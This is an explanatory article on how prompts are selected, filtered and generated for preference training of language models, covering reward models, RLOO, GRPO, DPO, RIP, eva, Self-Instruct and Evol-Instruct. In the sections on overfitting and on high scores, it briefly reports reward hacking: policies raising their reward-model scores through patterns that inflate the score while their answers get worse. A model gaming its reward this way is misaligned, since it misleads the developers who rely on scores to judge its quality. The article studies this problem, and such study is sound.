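# Self-generated prompts and automatic curricula in reinforcement learning from human feedback

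## What are prompts for in training from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, but most people can recognise a good answer. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and today it is one of several training stages. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, then imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then goes through preference training. Many models also practise on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

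Preference training starts with prompts, the requests that the model has to answer. In classic RLHF, people supply a fixed list of prompts. An automatic curriculum replaces that list with a procedure that chooses, orders or creates prompts using a measured signal, most often the scores from the same reward model that grades the answers. In some versions, the model being trained writes new prompts itself. These are called self-generated prompts, and the prompts it starts from, often written by people, are called seed prompts. How this change affects the model depends on what prompts are for in training.

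### From request to update

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper introducing ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, includes the sample prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt. It writes several responses to the career question by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the responses differ by chance. A second network, the reward model, takes the prompt with each response and outputs a single number as the score. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the process repeats with the next prompt.

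Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, and the next prompt is another draw from the dataset. Whoever fills the dataset therefore decides what the policy practises, whereas a chess program's own moves help decide which positions it practises on.

Suppose the policy writes four responses and they score 2, 1, 1 and 0. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average of the other three scores from each score. The differences, called advantages, are 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. The sign of an advantage determines whether training makes that response more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied RLOO to language models and found that it consistently beat proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, which needs an extra network to predict rewards.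 Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, doesn't need the extra network either. It subtracts the average of all four scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

If all four responses to a prompt score the same, every difference is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that prompt. GRPO's division also removes the size of the spread, so scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 produce exactly the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts whose responses vary little. Two developers with the same list of prompts can therefore give those prompts different weight just by choosing different algorithms.

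### Where the scores come from

The reward model learns its scores from comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt and had them rank the lot. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. To get from pairs to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ have rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

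$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards mean a coin toss, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the reward model that makes the labellers' actual choices most probable. For each pair, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other, it minimises

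$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is close to zero when the model puts the preferred response well ahead and grows large when it puts the wrong one well ahead.

The formula has limits, because no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of three people who each have consistent tastes but whose pooled votes form such a circle: the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two votes to one.

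More important for curricula, the comparisons determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to the reward of every response to the career question would not change any predicted preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that reward functions that differ only by such a prompt-specific amount also have the same optimal policy. This is harmless with a fixed list of prompts, but it becomes a problem when a procedure ranks prompts by reward. If responses to one prompt average 3 and responses to another average 1, the comparison data alone do not establish that the policy handles the first prompt better. The reward gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest reward among several responses to one prompt, avoids this problem because the arbitrary amount cancels out.

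### What the policy maximises

Left to chase the score alone, a policy can end up with odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

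Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $D$ is the distribution of training prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

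Most discussion of this formula concerns $r$ and $\beta$, but Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, draw attention to $D$. In the classical setup $D$ is fixed, and both the reward and the penalty are averages over it, so changing $D$ changes what training optimises even if the reward model and $\beta$ stay the same. In the InstructGPT paper's reward-model data, for example, 45.6% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked the model to generate text such as a story, and 3.5% asked it to classify something. With that mix as $D$, a one-point gain on generation adds thirteen times as much to the objective as a one-point gain on classification.

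There is a wrinkle, though. The objective has an exact solution, and *Direct Preference Optimization* derives it one prompt at a time:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. $D$ does not appear in it. A learner with unlimited capacity and unlimited time, practising on a $D$ that gave every possible prompt some weight, would end up with the same policy whatever the weights were. Real policies are nowhere near that. They have finitely many parameters, which all prompts share, and they see some tens of thousands of prompts out of an endless supply. On everything else their behaviour is a matter of generalisation, and that is why the choice of $D$ matters at all.

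Only experiments can show how much training on a narrow $D$ affects responses to other requests. Lambert cites Tülu 3, an openly documented model that kept its abilities across a broad set of other tasks after a stage of reinforcement learning only on mathematics prompts. This is reassuring about side effects, but a program checked the answers in that stage, so there was no reward model to make errors.

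The penalty also does not protect against unfamiliar prompts. The usual argument for it, which *Direct Preference Optimization* repeats, is that it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. But the penalty only compares the policy's distribution over responses to a given prompt with the reference model's. If the prompt is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, the policy can stay very close to the reference model, incur almost no penalty, and still receive meaningless scores.

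### Training with and without fresh responses

RLOO and GRPO are online methods: the current policy writes the responses it learns from. Offline methods use responses that people or earlier versions of the model have already written. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), from the paper of that name. It turns the exact solution above around, so that the reward becomes an expression in the policy's own probabilities, and puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. What remains is an ordinary loss over pairs,

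$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt.

Standard DPO trains only on prompts for which someone has compared responses. A newly written prompt has no comparisons, so a curriculum that uses DPO has to reintroduce a reward model. Ye and colleagues do this in rounds. In each round, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. DPO then trains on pairs in which the highest-scoring response is preferred and the lowest-scoring one is rejected. Each round is offline, but the responses are never more than one round old.

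Researchers disagree about which family works better. In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Zeng and colleagues argue that DPO performs worse when the policy's responses drift away from those in the dataset. They reproduce a comparison on dialogue data in which the language model GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and the rest were ties. Lambert puts DPO slightly behind, but says that among DPO and its relatives the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data, which is a good reason to study prompts closely. But much of the controlled evidence on prompts comes from small models, such as the 9-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained, and the developers of the largest systems have not published full details of their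 training.

### Three sets of prompts

Zeng and colleagues list two separate inputs to RLHF: a preference dataset for the reward model and a prompt dataset for the policy. They write $D$ for the prompt distribution of both. This shorthand is convenient and common, but the two distributions can differ from each other and from what users later ask.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a project in which all three differed. OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts, some from its customers and some written by labellers. It then trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts, all from customers. Those customers were using the Playground, a web page for trying the models out. OpenAI left out requests that reached its models through customers' finished products, so a large part of real use was missing from both sets. More than 96% of the data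 was in English.

A prompt shift is any difference between the prompts a model was trained on and those it later receives. If the policy's prompts differ from the reward model's, the scores may be wrong. If users' prompts differ from the policy's training prompts, the policy may be getting better at things few people want, even when the scores are accurate. The distribution of users' prompts is the hardest to determine, and it changes over time. Ye and colleagues treat the true target distribution as unknown. OpenAI had to ask labellers to write the earliest InstructGPT prompts because customers seldom gave instructions to the older GPT-3 models, which did not follow them well enough to make it worthwhile.

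"Overfitting" can refer to two different failures in training from human preferences. Reward-model overfitting happens before policy training, when the reward model fits its training comparisons but misjudges prompts or responses unlike them. OpenAI saw this after a single pass over shuffled comparisons and fixed it by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Reward overoptimisation happens later, when the policy's score keeps rising but the quality of its output, as people would judge it, stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to strong optimisation, which pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data. It can happen even when the reward model does well on held-out comparisons.

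### Why developers want new prompts

Cost is one reason to have a model write the prompts. In the InstructGPT project, the 31,000 prompts used to train the policy had no human labels, because the reward model graded the responses. People only had to supply the prompts at that stage, so if a model can write them, training can continue for as long as there is money for computing power.

Real requests also contain private information. OpenAI repeatedly told Playground customers that it might train on their data, filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts and took at most 200 prompts from each user. A developer without a widely used product, or whose customers refuse to let it train on their data, may have few real requests to start from.

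The third reason comes from Ye and colleagues, who argue that a model stops learning once it has got what it can from a static set of prompts. The advantages above show how this happens. When every response to a prompt earns nearly the same score, RLOO has almost nothing left to reinforce, and GRPO magnifies whatever small differences remain, which may be noise. Equal scores don't necessarily mean the answers are good, since the policy may be failing in the same way every time, or the reward model may be unable to tell its answers apart.

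A developer can try to improve on a fixed list of prompts by selecting, ordering or creating prompts. Selecting means keeping or favouring some prompts from an existing pool, which changes the weights in $D$ but cannot add prompts that the pool lacks. Ordering keeps the same prompts but changes when the policy is trained on them, which can matter because the policy changes during training. Creating adds new prompts to $D$. Many systems combine these approaches. For example, Ye and colleagues' method favours prompts on which it estimates high regret, meaning that the policy's expected reward falls far short of the best achievable, and then has a language model write variations on them.

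Selecting prompts from a log of real requests can distort the mix, but somebody sent each of them. A created prompt may be one that no user would send, and the reward model will score responses to it even if its training data contained nothing similar.

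## Which existing prompts are worth training on?

Developers usually already have a pool of prompts to choose from, such as a log of users' requests or a public dataset. They can automate the selection with few additions to the training setup, because the policy already generates several responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. But there are several ways to rank prompts by these scores, and the choice of ranking affects which prompts are kept.

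### Four signals from one set of scores

Let $r_1,\dots,r_N$ be the rewards of $N$ responses to one prompt. Four summaries of them are in common use:

$$m=\frac1N\sum_{i} r_i,\qquad v=\frac1N\sum_{i}(r_i-m)^2,\qquad g=\max_i r_i-\min_i r_i,\qquad \ell=\min_i r_i .$$

The mean reward $m$ measures how well the policy does on the prompt on average, and the lowest reward $\ell$ measures how bad its worst attempt is. The variance $v$ and the reward gap $g$ measure how much the attempts differ. Here are three invented prompts with four scored responses each:

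| Prompt | Rewards | Mean | Lowest | Variance | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.0, 8.2, 7.9, 8.1 | 8.05 | 7.9 | 0.0125 | 0.3 |
| Mixed | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Hard | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.3 |

A developer who chooses the prompt with the highest mean or minimum reward will pick the easy one, while choosing by the largest reward gap or variance picks the mixed one. The argument for the mixed prompt is that the policy can already write a response that scores 9 but often doesn't, so training can reinforce the good answer and discourage the bad one.

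The gap cannot distinguish the easy prompt from the hard one. If a good answer to the hard prompt would score 9, the policy's regret on that prompt is about 8 points, but this cannot be seen from its four attempts.

The mean has a different weakness, which is that comparison data cannot determine a constant added to all of one prompt's rewards. The easy prompt's rewards are exactly the hard prompt's plus 7, and that 7 is such a constant. In practice a single network scores every prompt, and the differences in score between prompts do carry some information, but part of it is about the topic. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found in *CoT-Self-Instruct* that each topic has its own distribution of scores, so a single cut-off for the whole pool changed the mix of topics.

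GRPO ignores the size of the spread, so it would give these three prompts equal weight. Under RLOO, the mixed prompt's advantages are twenty times as large as those of the other two. A developer using GRPO therefore has more reason to filter out prompts with small gaps beforehand than one using RLOO.

Much of the research on prompt selection comes from mathematics, where this disagreement hardly arises. If a program marks each answer 1 or 0 and the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the mean reward is $p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the mean determines the variance. The variance peaks at $p=0.5$ and is zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue for training on problems that the policy solves about half the time. Its method raises the difficulty when the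 average reward is above that target and lowers it when the average is below.

Two later papers also use problems with checkable answers. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) lowers a problem's priority each time all the answers to it earn the same reward. The priority never reaches zero, because the policy may learn to solve the problem later. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores problems with a strong signal and reuses them. With this reuse, accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training but then levelled off, and the ordinary run caught up.

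With a learned reward, four responses to a prompt can have a mean score of 6 whether they score 3, 5, 7 and 9 or all score 6. Advice to train on prompts of medium difficulty therefore doesn't apply directly, and a developer has to decide whether to select prompts by the mean of their scores or by the spread.

### Spending human labels where the reward model is unsure

All four signals assume that the reward model's scores are accurate. Active learning, an older branch of machine learning, instead selects the examples on which a new human judgment would improve the reward model most. Muldrew and colleagues (2024) and Das and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to preference training. Both collect comparisons in rounds and, in each round, focus on cases where the current model is uncertain. Ye and colleagues cite Das and colleagues for the finding that picking examples uniformly can lead to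 a worse policy than necessary.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind estimate that methods in this literature reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, and report a reduction of more than tenfold for their own method. They attach 100 small networks, each starting from different random weights, to one reward model. A 9-billion-parameter policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt. Each small network then estimates, for every pair of responses, the probability that a person would prefer the first. The method requests a label for the pair on which these estimates vary most.

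If half of the networks give a probability of 0.9 and the other half give 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and a label would help settle which response is better. If they all give 0.5, the variance is zero. They all rate the two responses as about equally good, so a label would be random. One prompt in the paper asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

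This differs from a large reward gap. All 100 networks may rank the 9 above the 3 on the mixed prompt. A human label would then barely improve the reward model, even though the policy could learn a lot from the pair.

Asghari and colleagues' method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard training on 200,000. The gain can't be credited to response selection alone, because the method also updates the policy and the reward model continuously. A larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the human raters and also graded the final results. The method selects only responses, going through its 200,000 prompts in a fixed random order, and the paper lists prompt selection as future work.

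### Does practice on hard prompts help?

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested difficulty most directly in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*. They had the policy write ten responses to each of about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and treated prompts whose responses had a lower mean reward as harder.

The measure is fairly reliable. GPT-4o independently rated the difficulty of 800 prompts, and its ratings placed them in the same quarter as the mean reward did more than 85% of the time. Two reward models with different training data ranked the prompts similarly (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), and so did two policies (0.68). More than 9,000 prompts were in the hardest quarter for both policies, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance.

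Xiao and colleagues overstate one piece of evidence that ten responses are enough. They cite a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value that low is evidence that the results from ten and twenty responses differ, although with so many prompts even a trivial difference would produce one.

They trained with DPO on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares their answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. The figures below are length-controlled win rates, in percent. "Tulu" is an 8-billion-parameter model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and Mistral has 7 billion parameters.

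| Training prompts | Tulu | Mistral | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.10 | 17.63 | 23.75 |
| Hardest quarter | 24.23 | 25.96 | 34.31 |
| Equal number of easier prompts, average of three draws | 29.53 | 28.62 | 34.76 |

Hard prompts helped, but less than easier ones. When Xiao and colleagues split the pool into quarters by difficulty and trained a separate model on each, results improved steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest. Removing the hardest quarter from the full set also slightly raised the win rates of Tulu and Mistral.

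For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference nearly vanished. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to greater model capacity, which can't mean size, because Tulu and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have the same number of parameters and come from the same base model. They differ in their later training, which for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already included preference training. Hard prompts may be of little use to a model that is just beginning preference training.

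Keeping the hard prompts but training on them last brought no visible gain here. This is a form of curriculum learning, the idea of training on easy examples before hard ones, which long predates language models. Tulu reached 33.78% with easy-to-hard ordering and 34.37% with the same prompts in random order. That difference is too small to show that ordering did harm, given that the three random draws of easier prompts ranged from 28.15% to 30.83%. The experiment fixed the order before training started, so it does not test a curriculum that keeps measuring difficulty as the policy improves.

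Xiao and colleagues then asked whether the preferred answers to hard prompts were too poor to learn from. Taking the best of twenty responses instead of five gave 33.64% and 33.17% in two versions of the experiment. Taking preferred answers from a 70-billion-parameter model gave 34.41% and 26.08%. They conclude that poor answers are not the cause. The test with twenty responses is better evidence for this, because a much larger model's answers may be so unlike what the policy would write that DPO has trouble using them.

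Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts did improve results. On AlpacaEval 2, Tulu scored 38.89% with this subset, against 34.37% with the full set and 33.48% with a random 30%. Mistral went from 29.24% to 31.43%. The 30% share was chosen after trying shares from 10% to 50% on Tulu, because it scored highest on AlpacaEval 2, and the paper suggests that others tune the share on a benchmark such as this one. AlpacaEval 2 is also the paper's main test, so part of Tulu's 4.5-point gain may come from picking the best of several runs.

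Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, is a cleaner test because the paper does not report choosing the share on it. On this benchmark, the smaller share beat the full set by 1.3 points for Tulu and 1.9 for Mistral. The same 30% share also beat the full set with two other reward models, though again on AlpacaEval 2.

### Filtering a noisy log

UltraFeedback is curated, but a raw log of user requests also contains pasted fragments, half-finished sentences and messages that ask for nothing. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, designed a filter for such logs called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). They reason that an unclear prompt makes the model guess what the user wanted, which leads to some bad responses and to responses that vary widely in quality. RIP therefore keeps a prompt only if its lowest-scoring response has a high enough reward and is long enough,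 and the reward gap is small enough. In the main experiment, each cut-off was the pool's median.

RIP would keep the easy prompt from the table of invented scores, drop the hard one because its rewards are low, and drop the mixed one because its gap is large. The description of the method and the separate tests of each signal both make clear that prompts with small gaps should be kept, but a listing in an appendix mistakenly reverses the condition, giving it as a gap greater than 0.042.

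Yu and colleagues applied the filter to 20,000 first messages from WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each, and ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored them. The filter kept 4,538 prompts. DPO on those prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.4% for DPO on all 20,000. The Arena-Hard scores were 43.1 and 37.9. Filtering more of the log to keep 20,000 prompts added less than a point on AlpacaEval 2.

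Responses were a better guide to which prompts to train on than the prompts themselves. When a 405-billion-parameter model was used to select useful prompts from their text alone, the Arena-Hard score rose, but the AlpacaEval 2 score was slightly lower than without filtering.

Most of RIP's gain comes from filtering on the lowest reward and the length. Those two conditions alone gave 57.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 42.3 on Arena-Hard, and the gap condition added only 0.7 and 0.8 points. The lowest reward was also better than the gap at removing low-quality prompts. Two large models judged 22.9% of the unfiltered prompts to be of low quality, compared with 10.4% after filtering on the lowest reward alone and 17.7% after filtering on the gap alone. Many of the removed prompts were useless for training, such as about 800 pieces of script-like dialogue that contained no request.

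Other prompts that RIP removed were good requests. About 650 prompts asked for a very short reply to a message, and RIP dropped most of them because the responses were short. It also removed every prompt that the judge models had refused to answer on safety grounds, 12% of the pool. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also means that the policy gets no training in declining such requests. They did not run a safety evaluation.

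### Large gaps or small ones?

Ye and colleagues, by contrast, favour prompts with a large reward gap as material for new prompts in their method, eva. To test that choice, they took a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already gone through one round of DPO and ran a second round, varying the signal used to select the UltraFeedback prompts that a language model would rewrite. The Gemma model's Arena-Hard win rate before the second round was 51.6%.

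| Signal for choosing prompts to rewrite | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Large reward gap | 60.1 |
| Best reward far above the average | 60.0 |
| Best reward far above the second best | 60.0 |
| High mean reward | 58.5 |
| None (uniform choice) | 57.5 |
| Low mean reward | 56.7 |
| High variance | 54.8 |
| Small reward gap | 52.3 |

The difference of almost eight points between choosing prompts with large gaps and choosing those with small gaps is hard to attribute to chance. The 2.6-point lead over uniform choice is less certain, because Ye and colleagues report only one result for each signal, and Yu and colleagues give 95% intervals of about two points either side for their own Arena-Hard scores. On AlpacaEval 2, choosing prompts with large gaps beat uniform choice by 1.9 points, and choosing prompts by how far the best reward exceeded the average did slightly better than either.

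High variance did surprisingly badly, given that it usually ranks prompts much as the gap does. The most likely reason is that eva samples prompts with probability proportional to the signal. The mixed prompt is 20 times as likely to be drawn as the easy one when the signal is the gap, but 400 times as likely when it is variance. Sampling by variance can therefore let a few prompts with extreme spreads dominate the new training set.

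Yu and colleagues' results on mean reward are consistent with those of Xiao and colleagues. Both experiments used UltraFeedback, and in both the higher-scoring prompts did somewhat better than the lower-scoring ones. The two experiments disagree about the gap. When Yu and colleagues trained on the half of their prompts with the largest gaps, the average reward on held-out prompts was lower than with the unfiltered pool (0.1799 against 0.1831), while the half with the smallest gaps did better (0.1854). Both teams used ArmoRM, so the choice of reward model can't explain the disagreement.

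Perhaps large gaps have different causes in noisy and curated pools. In WildChat, a large gap may come from a prompt that contains only code, which one response explains and another rewrites. In a curated set, it more often comes from a clear task that the policy sometimes gets wrong. But small gaps also had a slight advantage on HelpSteer2, a cleaner dataset with human ratings. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, drawn from a mix of ten models, so its gaps are a poor measure of what is difficult for one policy.

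Model strength explains less. Gemma started at 41.3% on Arena-Hard and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 21.3%, so Gemma may have been better able to learn from prompts with uneven results. Yet RIP also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama that started at 67.5%. With the same cut-offs as for the small model, filtering raised its score after DPO from 70.5% to 82.9%. Yu and colleagues did not report how much of that gain came from the gap condition.

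The most important difference between RIP and eva is probably what happens to a prompt after selection. RIP trains on the prompts it keeps. Eva rewrites prompts that have a large gap, then trains the policy on the new versions with new responses and scores. Rewriting can add details that a vague request lacked. Ye and colleagues also trained on large-gap prompts without rewriting them, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 51.6% to between 55.3% and 56.1%. Some or all of that gain may come from the additional training, because they did not test randomly selected prompts with the same extra round.

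An experiment that trained one model on large-gap and small-gap prompts from the same pool, with and without rewriting, would settle much of this. Until then, there is a considerably stronger case for removing prompts with a very low worst score from a raw log than for any rule about the gap.

### When a high score is a warning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used models with about 25 and 150 billion. They first added five million new prompts to an original million and found no improvement. They then kept the prompts with the lowest scores.

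Their reward model compares each response with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known solution. For other tasks, it is the best of several responses from the model before reinforcement learning. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning the reward model rated the policy's response above the reference. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score.

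They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, after adjusting for score differences between domains. This selection alone raised the large model's overall result on their harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. In tests on the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% made results worse.

This contradicts Xiao and colleagues less than it appears to. A low mean reward in their experiment can indicate a hard prompt, a bad prompt or a topic on which the reward model tends to score responses too low. A low score against a reference answer means that the policy did worse than an achievable answer, which is closer to regret. The high scores were also the unreliable ones here, so removing them removed many of the reward model's errors.

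Shen and colleagues also had some success with ordering prompts, but they ordered them by how much they could trust the reward rather than by difficulty. They began training with coding prompts, where tests check the answer, then added mathematics and finally everything else. On the large model, this ordering added about one point in coding, about one point in science and mathematics, and 0.3 points overall. In a human evaluation, their prompt selection and ordering together raised the large model's score from 64.4 to 67.6.

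*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, applied a similar test to whole datasets. Prompts from HelpSteer3 cover a wider range of tasks than those from the older HH-RLHF dataset, but the reward model had trouble scoring the responses reliably. The reward rose slowly during training while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The recipe used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF instead.

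## How does a model write new training prompts?

A developer who needs more prompts than a pool contains can have a language model write them. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that generated prompts tend to become less diverse as a dataset grows. Researchers have tried to counter this by showing the model a few examples, giving it an old prompt to rewrite or random keywords to use, or having it make a plan first. None of these methods measures which prompts are currently hard for the policy.

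Some methods for generating prompts began as ways to produce data for supervised fine-tuning, where every prompt needs a good answer. In preference training, the model generating the prompts only has to write ones that make sense, because the policy writes the answers and a reward model scores them.

### Imitating a few examples

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write tasks for its own fine-tuning. The 175-billion-parameter model had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The team and their labmates started the pool with 175 seed tasks they wrote. At each step, a program drew eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. New tasks joined the pool if they passed a filter.

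Many tasks also need an input. A request to check a sentence for grammar mistakes is useless without the sentence, so GPT-3 wrote the inputs too. For grammar checking, it wrote mostly correct sentences, so Wang and colleagues reversed the order for classification tasks. GPT-3 first listed the possible answers and then wrote an input to match each one.

The filter compared each new task with the whole pool using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the number of words two texts share in the same order. It rejected any task that scored 0.7 or more against an existing one. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so the pool could hold only one of them. "Compose a verse on the ocean" scores 0.33 against the sea poem, so the filter would accept it even though it asks for the same thing.

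The process produced 52,445 instructions with an average length of 16 words. One author checked a random 200, each with one input and answer. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the answer was acceptable in 58%. Preference training doesn't use the answers, so a prompt only needs an instruction and input that both make sense. These figures imply that between 71% and 79% of prompts meet that standard.

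Imitation also reproduces what is already common. Wang and colleagues expect the method to help mostly with tasks that appear often in the model's original training text, and little with unusual or creative requests. They suspect that it works best with large models.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applied this way of writing prompts to preference training. Their policy, built on Llama 2 70B, writes four answers to each new prompt, grades them out of five and then trains with DPO on the best and the worst. In the general method, the same model also writes the prompts. In the main experiments, though, Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote a fixed pool of prompts in advance to save time. Meta had already trained that model on more than a million human annotations. It worked from eight examples at a time, six of them drawn from 3,200 human-written prompts in Open Assistant,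 a public collection.

Yuan and colleagues checked whether the policy could have written the prompts itself. They gave each version of the policy 30 sets of examples, and every version wrote new prompts each time. After DPO, though, the policy tended to write a few prompts, add a separator and start answering them, so a developer would have to cut off the answers. Thirty cases inspected by hand are weak evidence about a pool of thousands, and nobody trained a model on the new prompts.

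When Yuan and colleagues plotted the new prompts by meaning, they covered much the same ground as the seeds. This was the aim, but gaps in the seeds also carry over. Open Assistant has few reasoning tasks, which they think is why their models improved less in mathematics, code and reasoning than in other subjects. They add that the prompts would ideally come from real users.

### Rewriting one prompt at a time

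Human-written prompts are mostly easy or moderately hard. *WizardLM* (2023) suggests this is because few annotators are experts and writing difficult requests is tiring. Its method, Evol-Instruct, has a language model make existing prompts harder in small steps. Each round applies one of six operations, chosen at random, to each prompt. Five make the prompt harder by adding a constraint, widening or deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding data such as code or a table. The sixth produces a new prompt.

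For example, the rewriter might start with the request "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". To add a constraint, it must make the prompt slightly harder using at most 20 extra words, and people must still be able to understand and answer it. It might add "each of which costs nothing and takes less than an hour a week". If the next round draws the sixth operation, the rewriter must write a new, rarer prompt in the same field with similar length and difficulty, such as "List five ways for a deep-sea welder to prepare for a desk job".

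The researchers ran four rounds of rewriting, starting from the 52,000 prompts used to train Alpaca, an early open model from Stanford. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had written those prompts using Self-Instruct's method and 175 human-written seeds. ChatGPT rewrote the prompts and answered the new ones. The researchers then trained LLaMA 7B on the final set of 250,000 prompts.

Rewriting sometimes fails, so Evol-Instruct discards a new version in four cases:

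- ChatGPT judges that it asks for the same thing as the old version.
- The answer to it contains the word "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and filler words.
- The new version copies phrases from the rewriting instructions, such as "given prompt".

The old version then goes back into the pool for another attempt. The rule about "sorry" is meant to remove prompts that are too hard to answer, but it would also remove requests that a model should decline. RIP, the filter for raw logs, has the same side effect.

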